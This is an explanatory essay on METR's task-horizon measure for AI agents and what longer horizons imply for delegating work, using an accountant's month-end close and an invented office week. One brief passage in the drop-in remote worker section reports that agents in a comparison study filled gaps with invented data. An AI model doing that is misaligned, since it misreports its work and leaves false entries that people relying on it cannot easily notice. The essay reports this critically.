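# What longer task horizons for AI agents imply for automating jobs and AI research

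## What a task horizon measures and what it means to automate work

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, opening files and searching the web. It uses the results of each action to choose the next, and continues until it stops or runs out of budget. The task horizon is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do on its own. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is always shorter.

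The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley with about 30 staff. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its funding from private philanthropy, though AI companies give it computing credits. People now cite its chart of task horizons in arguments about how soon agents will take over office work and the research that produces better agents.

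Both arguments rely on an inference from "agents can finish tasks of this length" to "agents can do this work". An ordinary example, closing a company's books at the end of each month, makes this inference easier to examine. The accountant checks the ledger against the bank's records, matches suppliers' invoices to orders, estimates costs that nobody has billed yet, explains anything unexpected to management and signs off on the figures.

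### How METR gets the number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started from 170 tasks, mostly software work. One of the shortest is a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data between two formats takes 56 minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

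Most of those times come from skilled professionals with about five years' experience who attempted the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers used their own estimates for 21 tasks that had no timings. On the two suites that hold the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. An agent's 50% success rate is therefore better than it sounds, although people and agents may fail for different reasons.

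Each agent then tried each task about eight times. Every run counts as a pass or a fail, and where a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues put the pass mark at human performance. Finally they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. With $t$ for the human time a task takes and $p$ for the agent's chance of success, the curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Fitting the formula gives $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p = 0.8$ and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h / 4^{1/\beta}$, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in the 2025 data.

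For example, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours. A ratio of four between the two horizons means $\beta = 1$, which simplifies the curve to $p = h/(h+t)$. On that curve, the model's success rate would fall gradually, with no sudden drop at 16 hours, from 94% on one-hour tasks to 73% on six-hour tasks and 29% on tasks that fill a 40-hour week.

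### Where horizons stand

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Mythos Preview later reached 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time on METR's chart had meanwhile shortened to about four months.

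Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether task horizons double every seven months or every four. Growing from 16 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little under three and a half doublings. That would take about two years at seven months per doubling and a bit over one year at four. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, has already estimated that the strongest available models can manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But he based this on converting scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into horizons, and Naam, who reports the estimate, thinks such conversions badly overstate what agents do in practice.

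The individual values at the top of the chart deserve little weight. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and the suite was running out of tasks that models fail. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14 and a half hours to eight or to 20. Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any one model's value, which is reasonable because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises every model's estimate and so affects the slope less. That is less reassuring when the question is whether the slope has just changed.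 Lee thought in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

The obvious remedy is to add more and longer tasks, but this is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it might be hard to find anyone with a job who could do it. On 20 November 2026, METR published an extended evaluation, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that improvement is still exponential on tasks whose results a program can check, and that models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment.

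### What the number leaves out

The formula does not include the agent's own running time. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in 40 minutes or take two days, and its horizon would be the same. So a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours, although people often read the chart that way.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "2-hour task" is one that takes two hours for a capable newcomer, someone who knows the field but not the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried agents on a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. The accountant is like a maintainer because she already knows her ledger. A temp who has never seen it might need two days for work she finishes in a morning, and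 a horizon is based on the temp's time. If the gap in accounting were as wide as in METR's code, a 16-hour horizon would cover tasks that take the accountant roughly one to three hours.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that a chart built on it does not address reliability at all. He is right as far as handing work over to a model is concerned. On the curve for Mythos Preview, the task length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time is 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. Even that is an extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support a 95% horizon, let alone a 99% one. The objection is weaker against the trend. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, practically the same pace as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so it is two to two and a half doublings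 behind the 50% horizon, which is less than a year at the current pace.

A success rate is also an average over tasks of very different difficulty, and METR's tasks are tidier than most office work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences: a program scores every result, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the agent to economize on a scarce resource, and very few punish mistakes. The close differs on nearly every count: colleagues have the missing receipts, the deadline is fixed, and the bank may see a wrong entry. Kwa and colleagues found that, at equal length, models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on clean ones. Horizons can also differ by a large factor between fields of work, and even within AI research, results on real assignments are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents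 in October had a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours.

### Task, project, job, occupation

A task horizon describes an agent's performance on tasks, each of which has a beginning, an end and a result that someone can judge. A project is a set of tasks that serve one result, and part of the work is finding out what those tasks are. A job is an ongoing responsibility that one employer gives to one person, and it keeps generating tasks and projects. An occupation is everyone who holds that kind of job, across all employers, together with the training and licences that go with it.

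The month-end close is a project. Here is how it might break down for an accountant in a mid-sized company, with invented but plausible hours:

| Task | Hours | How anyone knows it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Match invoices to orders and deliveries | 6 | The documents agree |
| Reconcile bank accounts with the ledger | 4 | The difference is zero |
| Post recurring entries (depreciation, payroll) | 3 | The entries follow fixed schedules |
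| Estimate costs not yet billed | 3 | The invoices arrive next month |
| Get missing facts from colleagues | 3 | The colleagues answer, eventually |
| Explain departures from the budget | 3 | Management accepts the explanation |
| Settle disputed items and sign off | 2 | Perhaps nobody knows until the audit |

All of these tasks are far shorter than 16 hours, so going by length alone, an agent with Mythos Preview's horizon should succeed at each of them more often than not. Even for the six-hour invoice matching, the curve for software tasks gives a 73% success rate. Suppose the agent does well on the first four of the seven tasks. Those take 16 of the 24 hours, so it does most of the close.

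The accountant still has her job, and most of her month is unchanged. The close takes 24 of her roughly 160 working hours. In the rest she prepares budgets, answers the auditors, works out how to book an unusual contract and trains a junior colleague. The 16 hours that the agent took over are a tenth of her month, and she'll spend some of them checking its work.

Her employer might see it differently. A firm with ten such accountants has gained up to 160 hours a month, the working time of one of them, and could decide to run the department with nine. An agent can therefore lead a firm to cut a job even if it can't do all of any one accountant's work. What happens to the occupation depends on things that tests of agents can't measure, such as whether companies buy more bookkeeping when it gets cheaper.

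Longer horizons blur the line between a task and a project. Work that takes a person several weeks is a project, and an agent that finishes it has planned and ordered the pieces itself. But in a benchmark, someone has already decided what the project is for and what counts as finished. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Such cases come up regularly in a job, and a job has no set end point, so a task does not become a job just by getting longer.

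### Assistance, delegation, full automation

The word "automate" covers at least three arrangements. The first is assistance, in which a person directs the work step by step. The accountant goes through the invoices herself while a model proposes a match for each, which she accepts or corrects. She works faster and can catch an error within seconds.

With delegation, the accountant hands over the whole task and uses the result after checking it. She gives the agent the bank files in the evening and finds the reconciliation in the morning, with a list of items it couldn't match. METR's tests resemble this arrangement most closely, since the agent gets a complete task and nobody steps in. However, METR uses a program to score each result with almost no effort, while the accountant has to check the work in the close herself. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how often the agent fails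 and how long she needs to detect a failure. The bank reconciliation is quick to check because a difference of zero is easy to see, though it isn't quite conclusive. An estimate of unbilled costs can look sensible and be wrong, and checking it properly may mean redoing it. The difficulty of checking is enough to explain some of the reluctance of firms to hand work over, which Faster, Please! describes.

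Full automation means that the work takes no human labor, not even to choose the tasks or check the results. To fully automate the close, a system would have to notice that the company has signed an unusual lease this month, get the missing receipts from the warehouse, settle the disputed invoice and release the figures without anyone reading them first. This is much harder than delegating each line of the table, because an accountant who delegates still decides what the lines are. Single tasks can be fully automated much earlier than the jobs they belong to. Accounting software was posting depreciation entries unattended long before language models existed, and companies continued to employ accountants.

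## From the length of tasks to the share of work that can be delegated

In spring 2025, the best agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person an hour. Many tasks at work, including writing most emails, take much less time. If agents could manage hour-long tasks, firms should have been able to automate a great many of these shorter ones. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why they had automated so few and why people were still writing their own emails.

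Ho, who works at the research group Epoch AI, doubts that people's underuse of the tools explains much. He cites a survey in which 27% of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of those, 58% said AI tools were not helpful, required or used in their work, while only 14% gave not understanding how to use them as the reason. He puts more weight on the agents' limits. They often lack context that a task depends on, such as what two people agreed in conversation. A 50% success rate is also too low for most purposes. METR measured its horizons mostly on software tasks, which may be a poor guide to other tasks.

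Ho's best illustration of this last problem comes from Tamay Besiroglu, who pointed out that on a horizon chart based on chess, the computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. In the other direction, Ho mentions OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores. People solved about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time solved a little over 40%.

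Ho's point about reliability has weakened since then. He calculated that a one-hour horizon at 50% success shrinks to less than a minute at 99%. The same calculation for Claude Mythos Preview gives about ten minutes, which is long enough to write many emails. By that measure, the puzzle is harder to solve now than when Ho posed it. The time horizon alone can't solve it, because how much of a job agents can take over also depends on how long the job's tasks are and how much effort it takes to brief an agent and check its results.

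### An invented week

On METR's fitted curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours is $p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$. For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon $h$ is 16 hours, probably a low estimate, and the slope $\beta$ is about 1. A hypothetical office worker with a 40-hour week spends 12 hours on 15-minute tasks, 16 hours on two-hour tasks and 12 hours on one long task. The last column shows the results if the horizon doubles while $\beta$ stays the same.

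| Part of the week | Hours | Success with a 16-hour horizon | Success with a 32-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tasks of 15 minutes | 12 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 8 tasks of 2 hours | 16 | 88.9% | 94.1% |
| 1 task of 12 hours | 12 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| Whole week, weighted by hours | 40 | 82% | 89% |

The week is fictional, and its percentages are calculated, not measured from anyone's job. The share of the week that the agent could take over depends on how reliable her employer needs it to be, so it can be much lower than the 82% that the horizon suggests. If the employer only hands over tasks on which the agent succeeds at least 90% of the time, the two-hour tasks fall just short. Only the 15-minute tasks qualify, and they fill 30% of her hours. If the employer requires 99%, no tasks qualify.

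One doubling of the horizon raises the average by only seven points, but at the 99% bar the share of the week that qualifies rises from nothing to 30%. At the 90% bar it rises from 30% to 70%, because the two-hour tasks now pass. The jumps are this large partly because the example has only three task lengths, and a real week would have a smoother spread. Even so, each doubling doesn't add a fixed amount of work that can be delegated.

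The figures also depend on the curve. If the 80% horizon were 3.1 hours instead of the four the table assumes, $\beta$ would be about 0.85. The average would be 80% before the doubling and 87% after it, and the 15-minute tasks would fall short of even a 98% success rate until the horizon doubled. Uncertainty about $h$ matters more. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and with $\beta$ at 1, those two values give averages of 66% and 94% for this week.

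If her work is not software, the right horizon could lie well outside that range. In 2025, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Even a much smaller reduction, to a two-hour horizon (an eighth of the software figure), lowers the average for the week to 51% and leaves even the 15-minute tasks below 90%.

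In his reply to the essay, Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's horizon paper, broadly agreed with Ho about differences between fields. He predicted that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor, but that AI performance on them would improve at similar rates. In that case, an eightfold gap is a delay of three doublings, or about a year at the recent pace of four months per doubling.

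The formula is also only approximate for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. So going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

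In the invented week, cutting half-hour tasks into five-minute ones would therefore do little for reliability. The ten-minute figure for 99% success is also very uncertain, because it falls inside the flat stretch, where a slight change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. Kwa thinks that fitting a 99% horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabeled. METR's whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks.

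### When handing a task over pays

A reliability bar is a crude substitute for comparing costs. Suppose the office worker needs $t$ hours to do a task herself. If she delegates it, she spends $B$ hours briefing the agent and $C$ hours checking what comes back. With probability $p(t)$ the result is good. Otherwise she throws it away and does the task herself, which takes the full $t$ hours. On average, delegation costs her $B + C + (1-p(t))\,t$ hours, so it pays when

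$$B + C < p(t)\, t$$

The agent's computing bill, converted into hours of her pay, belongs on the left-hand side too.

For a two-hour task with an 89% chance of success, she can spend up to 107 minutes on briefing and checking before delegating stops saving her time. For a 15-minute task, the limit is just under 15 minutes. Explaining the background to a delicate email can easily take as long as writing it, and in that case she would be right to write it herself even if the agent writes excellent emails. This partly explains Ho's puzzle, because a short task leaves little time to save and may not take less time to explain than a long one.

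Long tasks can be worth delegating even when the agent often fails. The agent fails the 12-hour task 43% of the time, but delegating it still saves her time on average if she can brief the agent and check its work in less than 6.9 hours. Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar is therefore weaker when a bad result is quick to spot. However, with $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side of the rule equals $ht/(h+t)$, which approaches $h$ as tasks get longer but never reaches it. One attempt by an agent with a 16-hour horizon therefore can't save her more than 16 hours on average, however long the task is.

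The rule is too pessimistic in one way, because she can often repair a failed attempt or have the agent try again. It is too optimistic in another, since it assumes that she catches every failure. Let $m$ be the probability that her check misses a bad result, and $L$ the cost of a missed one, in hours. She now redoes the task only when she notices the failure, and pays $L$ when she doesn't. The condition becomes

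$$B + C < p(t)\, t - (1-p(t))\, m\, (L - t)$$

Suppose she misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure takes 40 hours to clean up. On a two-hour task, the most time she can spend on briefing and checking falls from 107 minutes to 81. If cleaning up took 400 hours, that limit would be below zero, so she shouldn't delegate the task even if briefing and checking took no time.

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side reaches zero at the break-even point, $L = h/m + t$. For a 16-hour horizon and a one-in-ten miss rate, that is 160 hours plus the length of the task. Doubling the horizon roughly doubles the loss she can tolerate. Halving the share of failures she misses has the same effect, so a firm can get the benefit of a longer horizon by checking better, provided that better checks don't take too long. This limit on the loss is also why some short tasks stay with people. An accountant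 may need only a few minutes to release a large payment, but the possible loss doesn't depend on how long the task takes.

All of this assumes that the office worker makes no mistakes, which biases the comparison against the agent. As Ho notes, the people METR paid to attempt its tasks succeeded on only about half of the hour-long ones. He doesn't think this excuses the agents' failures, because many of those people lacked the expertise or got bored, and the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. If a firm knows how often its staff make costly mistakes that nobody catches, it should count the ones an agent would avoid as a benefit of delegating.

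Another way around low reliability would be to cut long tasks into short ones and check the pieces along the way, but checking takes time. If the worker splits her 12-hour task into 48 pieces of 15 minutes, the agent succeeds at each piece 98.5% of the time. Without checks, if every piece must be right and failures are independent, the chance of getting through all 48 is only about 48%, compared with 57% for the whole task. Ho takes the idea of splitting tasks to its extreme, where an agent that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. He calls this absurd because each fragment depends on the others for context and it becomes hard to tell which fragment caused a failure.

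### What the week looks like after checking

The rule lets us estimate how much time the office worker saves. Suppose briefing and checking take 6 minutes for each 15-minute task, 30 minutes for each two-hour task and three hours for the 12-hour task. Delegating is then worthwhile for all 57 tasks. Briefing and checking take 11.8 hours a week, and redoing failed work takes another 7.1 hours. Even after delegating everything, she still works almost 19 hours, so the agent saves her 53% of the week rather than 82%.

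When the horizon doubles, the expected number of failures falls from about 2.1 a week to 1.1, and redoing them takes 4.3 hours. Briefing and checking still take 11.8 hours, because she doesn't know in advance which of the 57 results are bad. Her time saving rises from 53% to 60%. Even if the agent never failed, she would still spend those 11.8 hours as long as she kept checking. The estimate also assumes that finished work never waits for her attention.

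Kwa has warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. His main reason, which the arithmetic above leaves out, is that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more human labor. In the invented week, suppose the longer horizon halved the number of failures, but each remaining one took twice as long to sort out as the calculation assumes. Failures would then take up 8.6 hours a week, compared with 7.1 before the doubling, and she would be slightly worse off with the better agent.

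He also warns that a horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated. Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating, especially when errors are serious and hard to detect. He thinks that converting horizons into saved labor requires data that a benchmark doesn't contain. Researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and doing parts by hand, on tasks of different lengths and with agents of different horizons. He suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools. Without it, the 6 minutes, 30 minutes and three hours above are guesses.

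### How long real tasks are

The mix of task lengths is the other invented assumption, but there is some evidence about it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT asked American workers how long specific pieces of work in their occupations take. They drew the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does, and kept those where a language model could plausibly save time. The median piece of work took 2.75 hours. A tenth took half an hour or less, and a tenth took 25 hours or more.

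Average task length differed greatly between job families. Tasks took an average of 1.3 hours in healthcare support, 3.2 hours in office and administrative jobs, 13.7 hours in business and financial operations, which includes accountants, and 20.2 hours in computer and mathematical jobs.

So Ho's premise that most tasks are short is roughly right, but it may not hold for most working hours. The overall average task length was 10.6 hours, about four times the median, so a minority of long tasks would account for most of the working time if every task came up equally often. On the Mythos Preview curve, the success rate would be 97% for half-hour tasks, 85% for tasks of median length and 39% for 25-hour tasks.

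Tasks do not come up equally often. A worker may answer the phone 20 times a day and write one report a quarter. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a working day each of nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks takes up. They multiplied how often workers do a task, which O\*NET surveys record, by how long it takes each time, which no public dataset records. To estimate these durations, they had a language model, GPT-5.2, judge which task takes longer in every pair within an occupation. Then they solved for durations that fit this ranking and add up to a seven-hour day.

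The researchers first asked a model for the durations directly, but the answers added up to more hours than people work, so they used rankings instead. In five occupations, with 10 or 11 workers each, the ranking from the solved durations agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker's did. The constraints don't fully determine the durations, so the researchers also sampled other solutions that fit them for each occupation. On average, the sampled solution furthest from the published one differed from it by a total of 1.5 hours a day across the occupation's tasks. The results are shares of time, so they complement the durations that Mertens and colleagues collected but can't replace them.

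Estimates of how much of a job AI could affect depend heavily on how much time each task takes. Researchers call a task "exposed" if a language model could substantially cut the time it takes. By the usual count, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including treatment plans, records and referrals, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these take up only 16% of the therapist's time. For actuaries, only 37% of tasks are exposed, but those tasks, such as analyzing statistics and calculating premiums, take up 89% of their hours.

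Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that dropped out were clerical or customer-service jobs, and several of the newcomers were analytical ones, such as economists, statisticians and credit analysts. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks dropped out even though 80% of their time is exposed, because other occupations ranked higher. In some of the analytical jobs, one or two research, drafting or modeling tasks account for most of the exposed time. If those are also the long tasks, which seems likely, a longer horizon would make the most difference in these jobs.

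### How steeply success falls with length

Everything so far relies on METR's finding that agents do much worse on longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues tested this on tasks outside software and found that length hardly mattered.

The researchers had GPT-5 write short examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks, with all the necessary information in the prompt. They gave these to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which had to answer in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. After excluding careless or inexperienced raters, they had 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples.

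The models scored 7 or better 60% of the time and 9 in 27% of cases. When tasks were ten times longer, the log-odds of a 7 or better (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by only 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate by 6.6 percentage points. In half of the 22 job families, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08 for a tenfold increase in length. For a single strong model, with $\beta = 1$, the fall is 2.3. The METR refit is probably flatter because it mixes models of very different ability.

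The two slopes imply different kinds of progress. On a steep curve, models go from almost always failing at tasks of a given length to almost always succeeding within a few doublings of the horizon, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. On a flat curve, which they call a rising tide, models improve at tasks of all lengths together. Their results fit the rising tide, since the newer models they tested were better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%.

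A time horizon is a poor summary when the success curve is flat, meaning that success rates change little with task length, because a small improvement then moves the 50% point a long way. Mertens and colleagues find that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart. They caution that this number depends on the slope of the curve and prefer to track success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. The flat curve also explains why the task length at which the best models reached 80% success never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied.

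Mertens and colleagues rule out some simple explanations for the large gap between the two sets of results. METR included very short tasks that nearly every model passes, but dropping the shortest ones only changed the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers may have misjudged how long their tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Pooling models doesn't explain it either, because the curves for individual models are also flat. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have definite right answers, while many of the tasks Mertens and colleagues used are open-ended and require a wider mix of skills.

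The difference in field can't be the whole explanation, because the slope was still only 0.29 in computer and mathematical occupations, the family closest to METR's tasks. The format of the test seems at least as important. Each prompt supplied the relevant facts, and the model only had to write a page or so. A worker who says that a task takes 20 hours is probably including the time to collect those facts and try things out, which the model didn't have to do. Answers to long tasks may also be harder to judge by reading. If raters miss more mistakes in them than in answers to short tasks, the curve will look flatter than it is.

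Mertens and colleagues offer a way of thinking about the slope that fits this explanation. In a task made up of a chain of steps, a fatal mistake at any step ruins the result. Success therefore falls steeply with task length if longer tasks have longer chains, but hardly at all if they mainly take a person more reading and thinking without adding many steps that can go fatally wrong. An agent that edits files and runs programs for hours has to get through a much longer chain than a model that writes one memo.

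Figures from OpenAI support a steep curve for this kind of work. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting the formula to just these two points gives a $\beta$ of about 0.66 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The log-odds of success would then fall by 1.5 for a tenfold increase in task length, a slope more than five times as steep as the one Mertens and colleagues found. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, which gives a $\beta$ of 1 and a horizon of about 50 minutes.

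Two points make a very rough curve, but the comparison may explain the disagreement between Naam and Kwa. On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The 80% horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the curve also became flatter. Naam argues from OpenAI's data at 80% success that agents are falling ever further behind what METR's chart would predict. He may be right about 80% even if Kwa's constant-factor prediction holds up reasonably well at 50%. Because of the flattening, the second column of percentages in the table of the invented week, which keeps $\beta$ fixed while $h$ doubles, may also be too optimistic about short tasks in real workplaces.

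For reading and writing self-contained texts, the flat curve is probably the better guide. If the office worker's whole week consisted of such work, the best models of late 2025 would have had an average success rate of about 69%, with roughly 75% on her 15-minute tasks and 64% on the 12-hour one. They would not have come close to 90% on any of her tasks. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time. They regard this as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has.

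Mertens and colleagues expect a rising tide to give workers and governments several years to adapt, since models should not suddenly become able to do any whole group of tasks. That depends on whether firms delegate gradually as success rates rise. If a firm instead waits until models reach 90% on a task, then on their trend the 15-minute tasks would qualify around late 2028 and the 12-hour task a little over a year later. On a steep curve with $\beta = 1$, the horizon would have to grow 48-fold to get from the 15-minute tasks to the 12-hour one, which would take nearly two years at four months per doubling. The office worker's job could therefore stay the same for several years while models steadily improve, and then her whole week could become eligible for delegation faster than on the steep curve.

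## The drop-in remote worker

In the invented week, the office worker keeps her job however long the agent's task horizon gets. She chooses what to delegate, briefs the agent and checks its work. A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that could take over the job itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described one in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). It would join a company, be onboarded like a human hire, message its colleagues and use the company's software. It would also complete big projects on its own that would take a person weeks.

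A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a firm could put into an existing computer-based job and onboard like a new employee, without redesigning the work. It has to do the job as well as a competent person would.

A chatbot falls well short of this definition because it answers a question and then stops. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any of the company's documents. A coding agent comes closer because it can work on a whole task for hours and hand in the result. But it mostly does one kind of work, using files and a command line that suit it, and a developer decides what it does next. A system that beat humans at every task would go far beyond the definition. An average bookkeeper is good enough to keep her job, so a system that matched her would be a drop-in bookkeeper even if it wrote advertising copy badly.

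Aschenbrenner moves quickly from an agent that can join a company to one that can automate "all the jobs that could be done remotely". The two are better treated separately, because a drop-in bookkeeper could exist years before a drop-in architect, and his larger economic claims require agents that can do nearly all remote jobs.

### What it needs besides a long horizon

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 couldn't work on a problem for long, go through onboarding or use a computer the way a person does. He estimated that a model could then think coherently for a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which he equated to a few minutes of a person's thinking. Several months of thinking would take millions of tokens. A 16-hour horizon is still short of the weeks he had in mind, but of the three abilities, working for long has the clearest upward trend. The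 example of the accountant's month illustrates the other two.

A remote bookkeeper may have records in an accounting package, on a bank's website and in a colleague's spreadsheet, and she uses a screen and a mouse to reach them all. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. People mostly worked through the visible interfaces of programs. Agents wrote code for almost everything, even design, and their work was worse. Writing code is a good way to reconcile two files, but it doesn't help much when a bank offers only a website.

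The bookkeeper also has to notice when a receipt is missing, work out who might have it, ask them for it, and leave the entry open until they reply. The agents in the comparison often filled gaps in their work with invented data instead. In bookkeeping, that is worse than stopping, because a false entry looks complete and the gap is harder to notice.

A human remote worker also remembers what she learns, so by her second month she knows which supplier always invoices late. METR's horizons compare agents with a capable newcomer, but a drop-in worker has to know the particular job after a few weeks. Aschenbrenner hoped models could learn it by taking in very large amounts of text at once, which assumes that somebody has written down what the newcomer needs to know.

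Finally, she takes on new work without detailed instructions. When the company signs an unusual contract, her manager forwards it with a one-line note and expects her to work out what to do. A longer horizon helps with some of this, since an agent must keep track of its own work over a long task. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions, so an agent can reach a very long horizon without asking any questions.

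### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent completes every task it gets, but does nothing until someone assigns the next one. Whether it is a drop-in worker depends on the job. A translator at an agency receives one text after another from a project manager, so the agent can replace her. The accountant's manager just expects the books to be closed each month. If the agent replaced the accountant, someone would still have to do part of her job by dividing that work into seven tasks, noticing the unusual lease, and adding an eighth task for it.

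All employees get some assignments, though, and the agent Aschenbrenner describes waits for someone to give it big projects. An agent should count as a drop-in remote worker if a manager can treat it like a competent person who has spent the same time in the job, without having to assign it work more often.

Now suppose an agent can do all of the accountant's work, but only after the company has moved every invoice into one system, written out its rules and appointed someone to handle exceptions. This agent is not a drop-in worker, although it may save the company just as much money. The concept is meant to separate systems that firms can adopt quickly from those that require a reorganization, which may take years. The boundary is a little fuzzy, because firms also prepare accounts, manuals and training for people. An agent still counts as a drop-in worker if it needs a login and a pile of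 documents, which is ordinary onboarding, but not if the company has to rebuild its invoice system for it.

### Would adoption be sudden?

Aschenbrenner expects a "sonic boom" in the commercial use of AI. To use systems weaker than a drop-in worker, firms must change their workflows and build infrastructure. A drop-in worker avoids most of that work. If models improve faster than firms reorganize, the drop-in worker will arrive while firms are still using only a fraction of what earlier systems could do, and the economic value of AI will jump.

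Suppose agents can do 40% of some kind of office work, but only in firms that have reorganized, and a fifth of firms have done so. Agents then do 8% of that work overall. If a system arrives that can do all of it in any firm, the share AI can do jumps from 8% to 100%. If every firm had reorganized beforehand, the share would have jumped from 40%.

One objection is that firms have good reasons to redesign work well before a drop-in worker exists, and some are already doing so. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, the freelance marketplace Upwork now calls itself a "work delivery platform". A client states the result it wants, and Upwork chooses the combination of people and machines to produce it. Andrew Rabinovich, who leads AI at Upwork, believes the platform's work consists of 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published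 with Upwork in November 2026, reports that clients are also requesting AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways.

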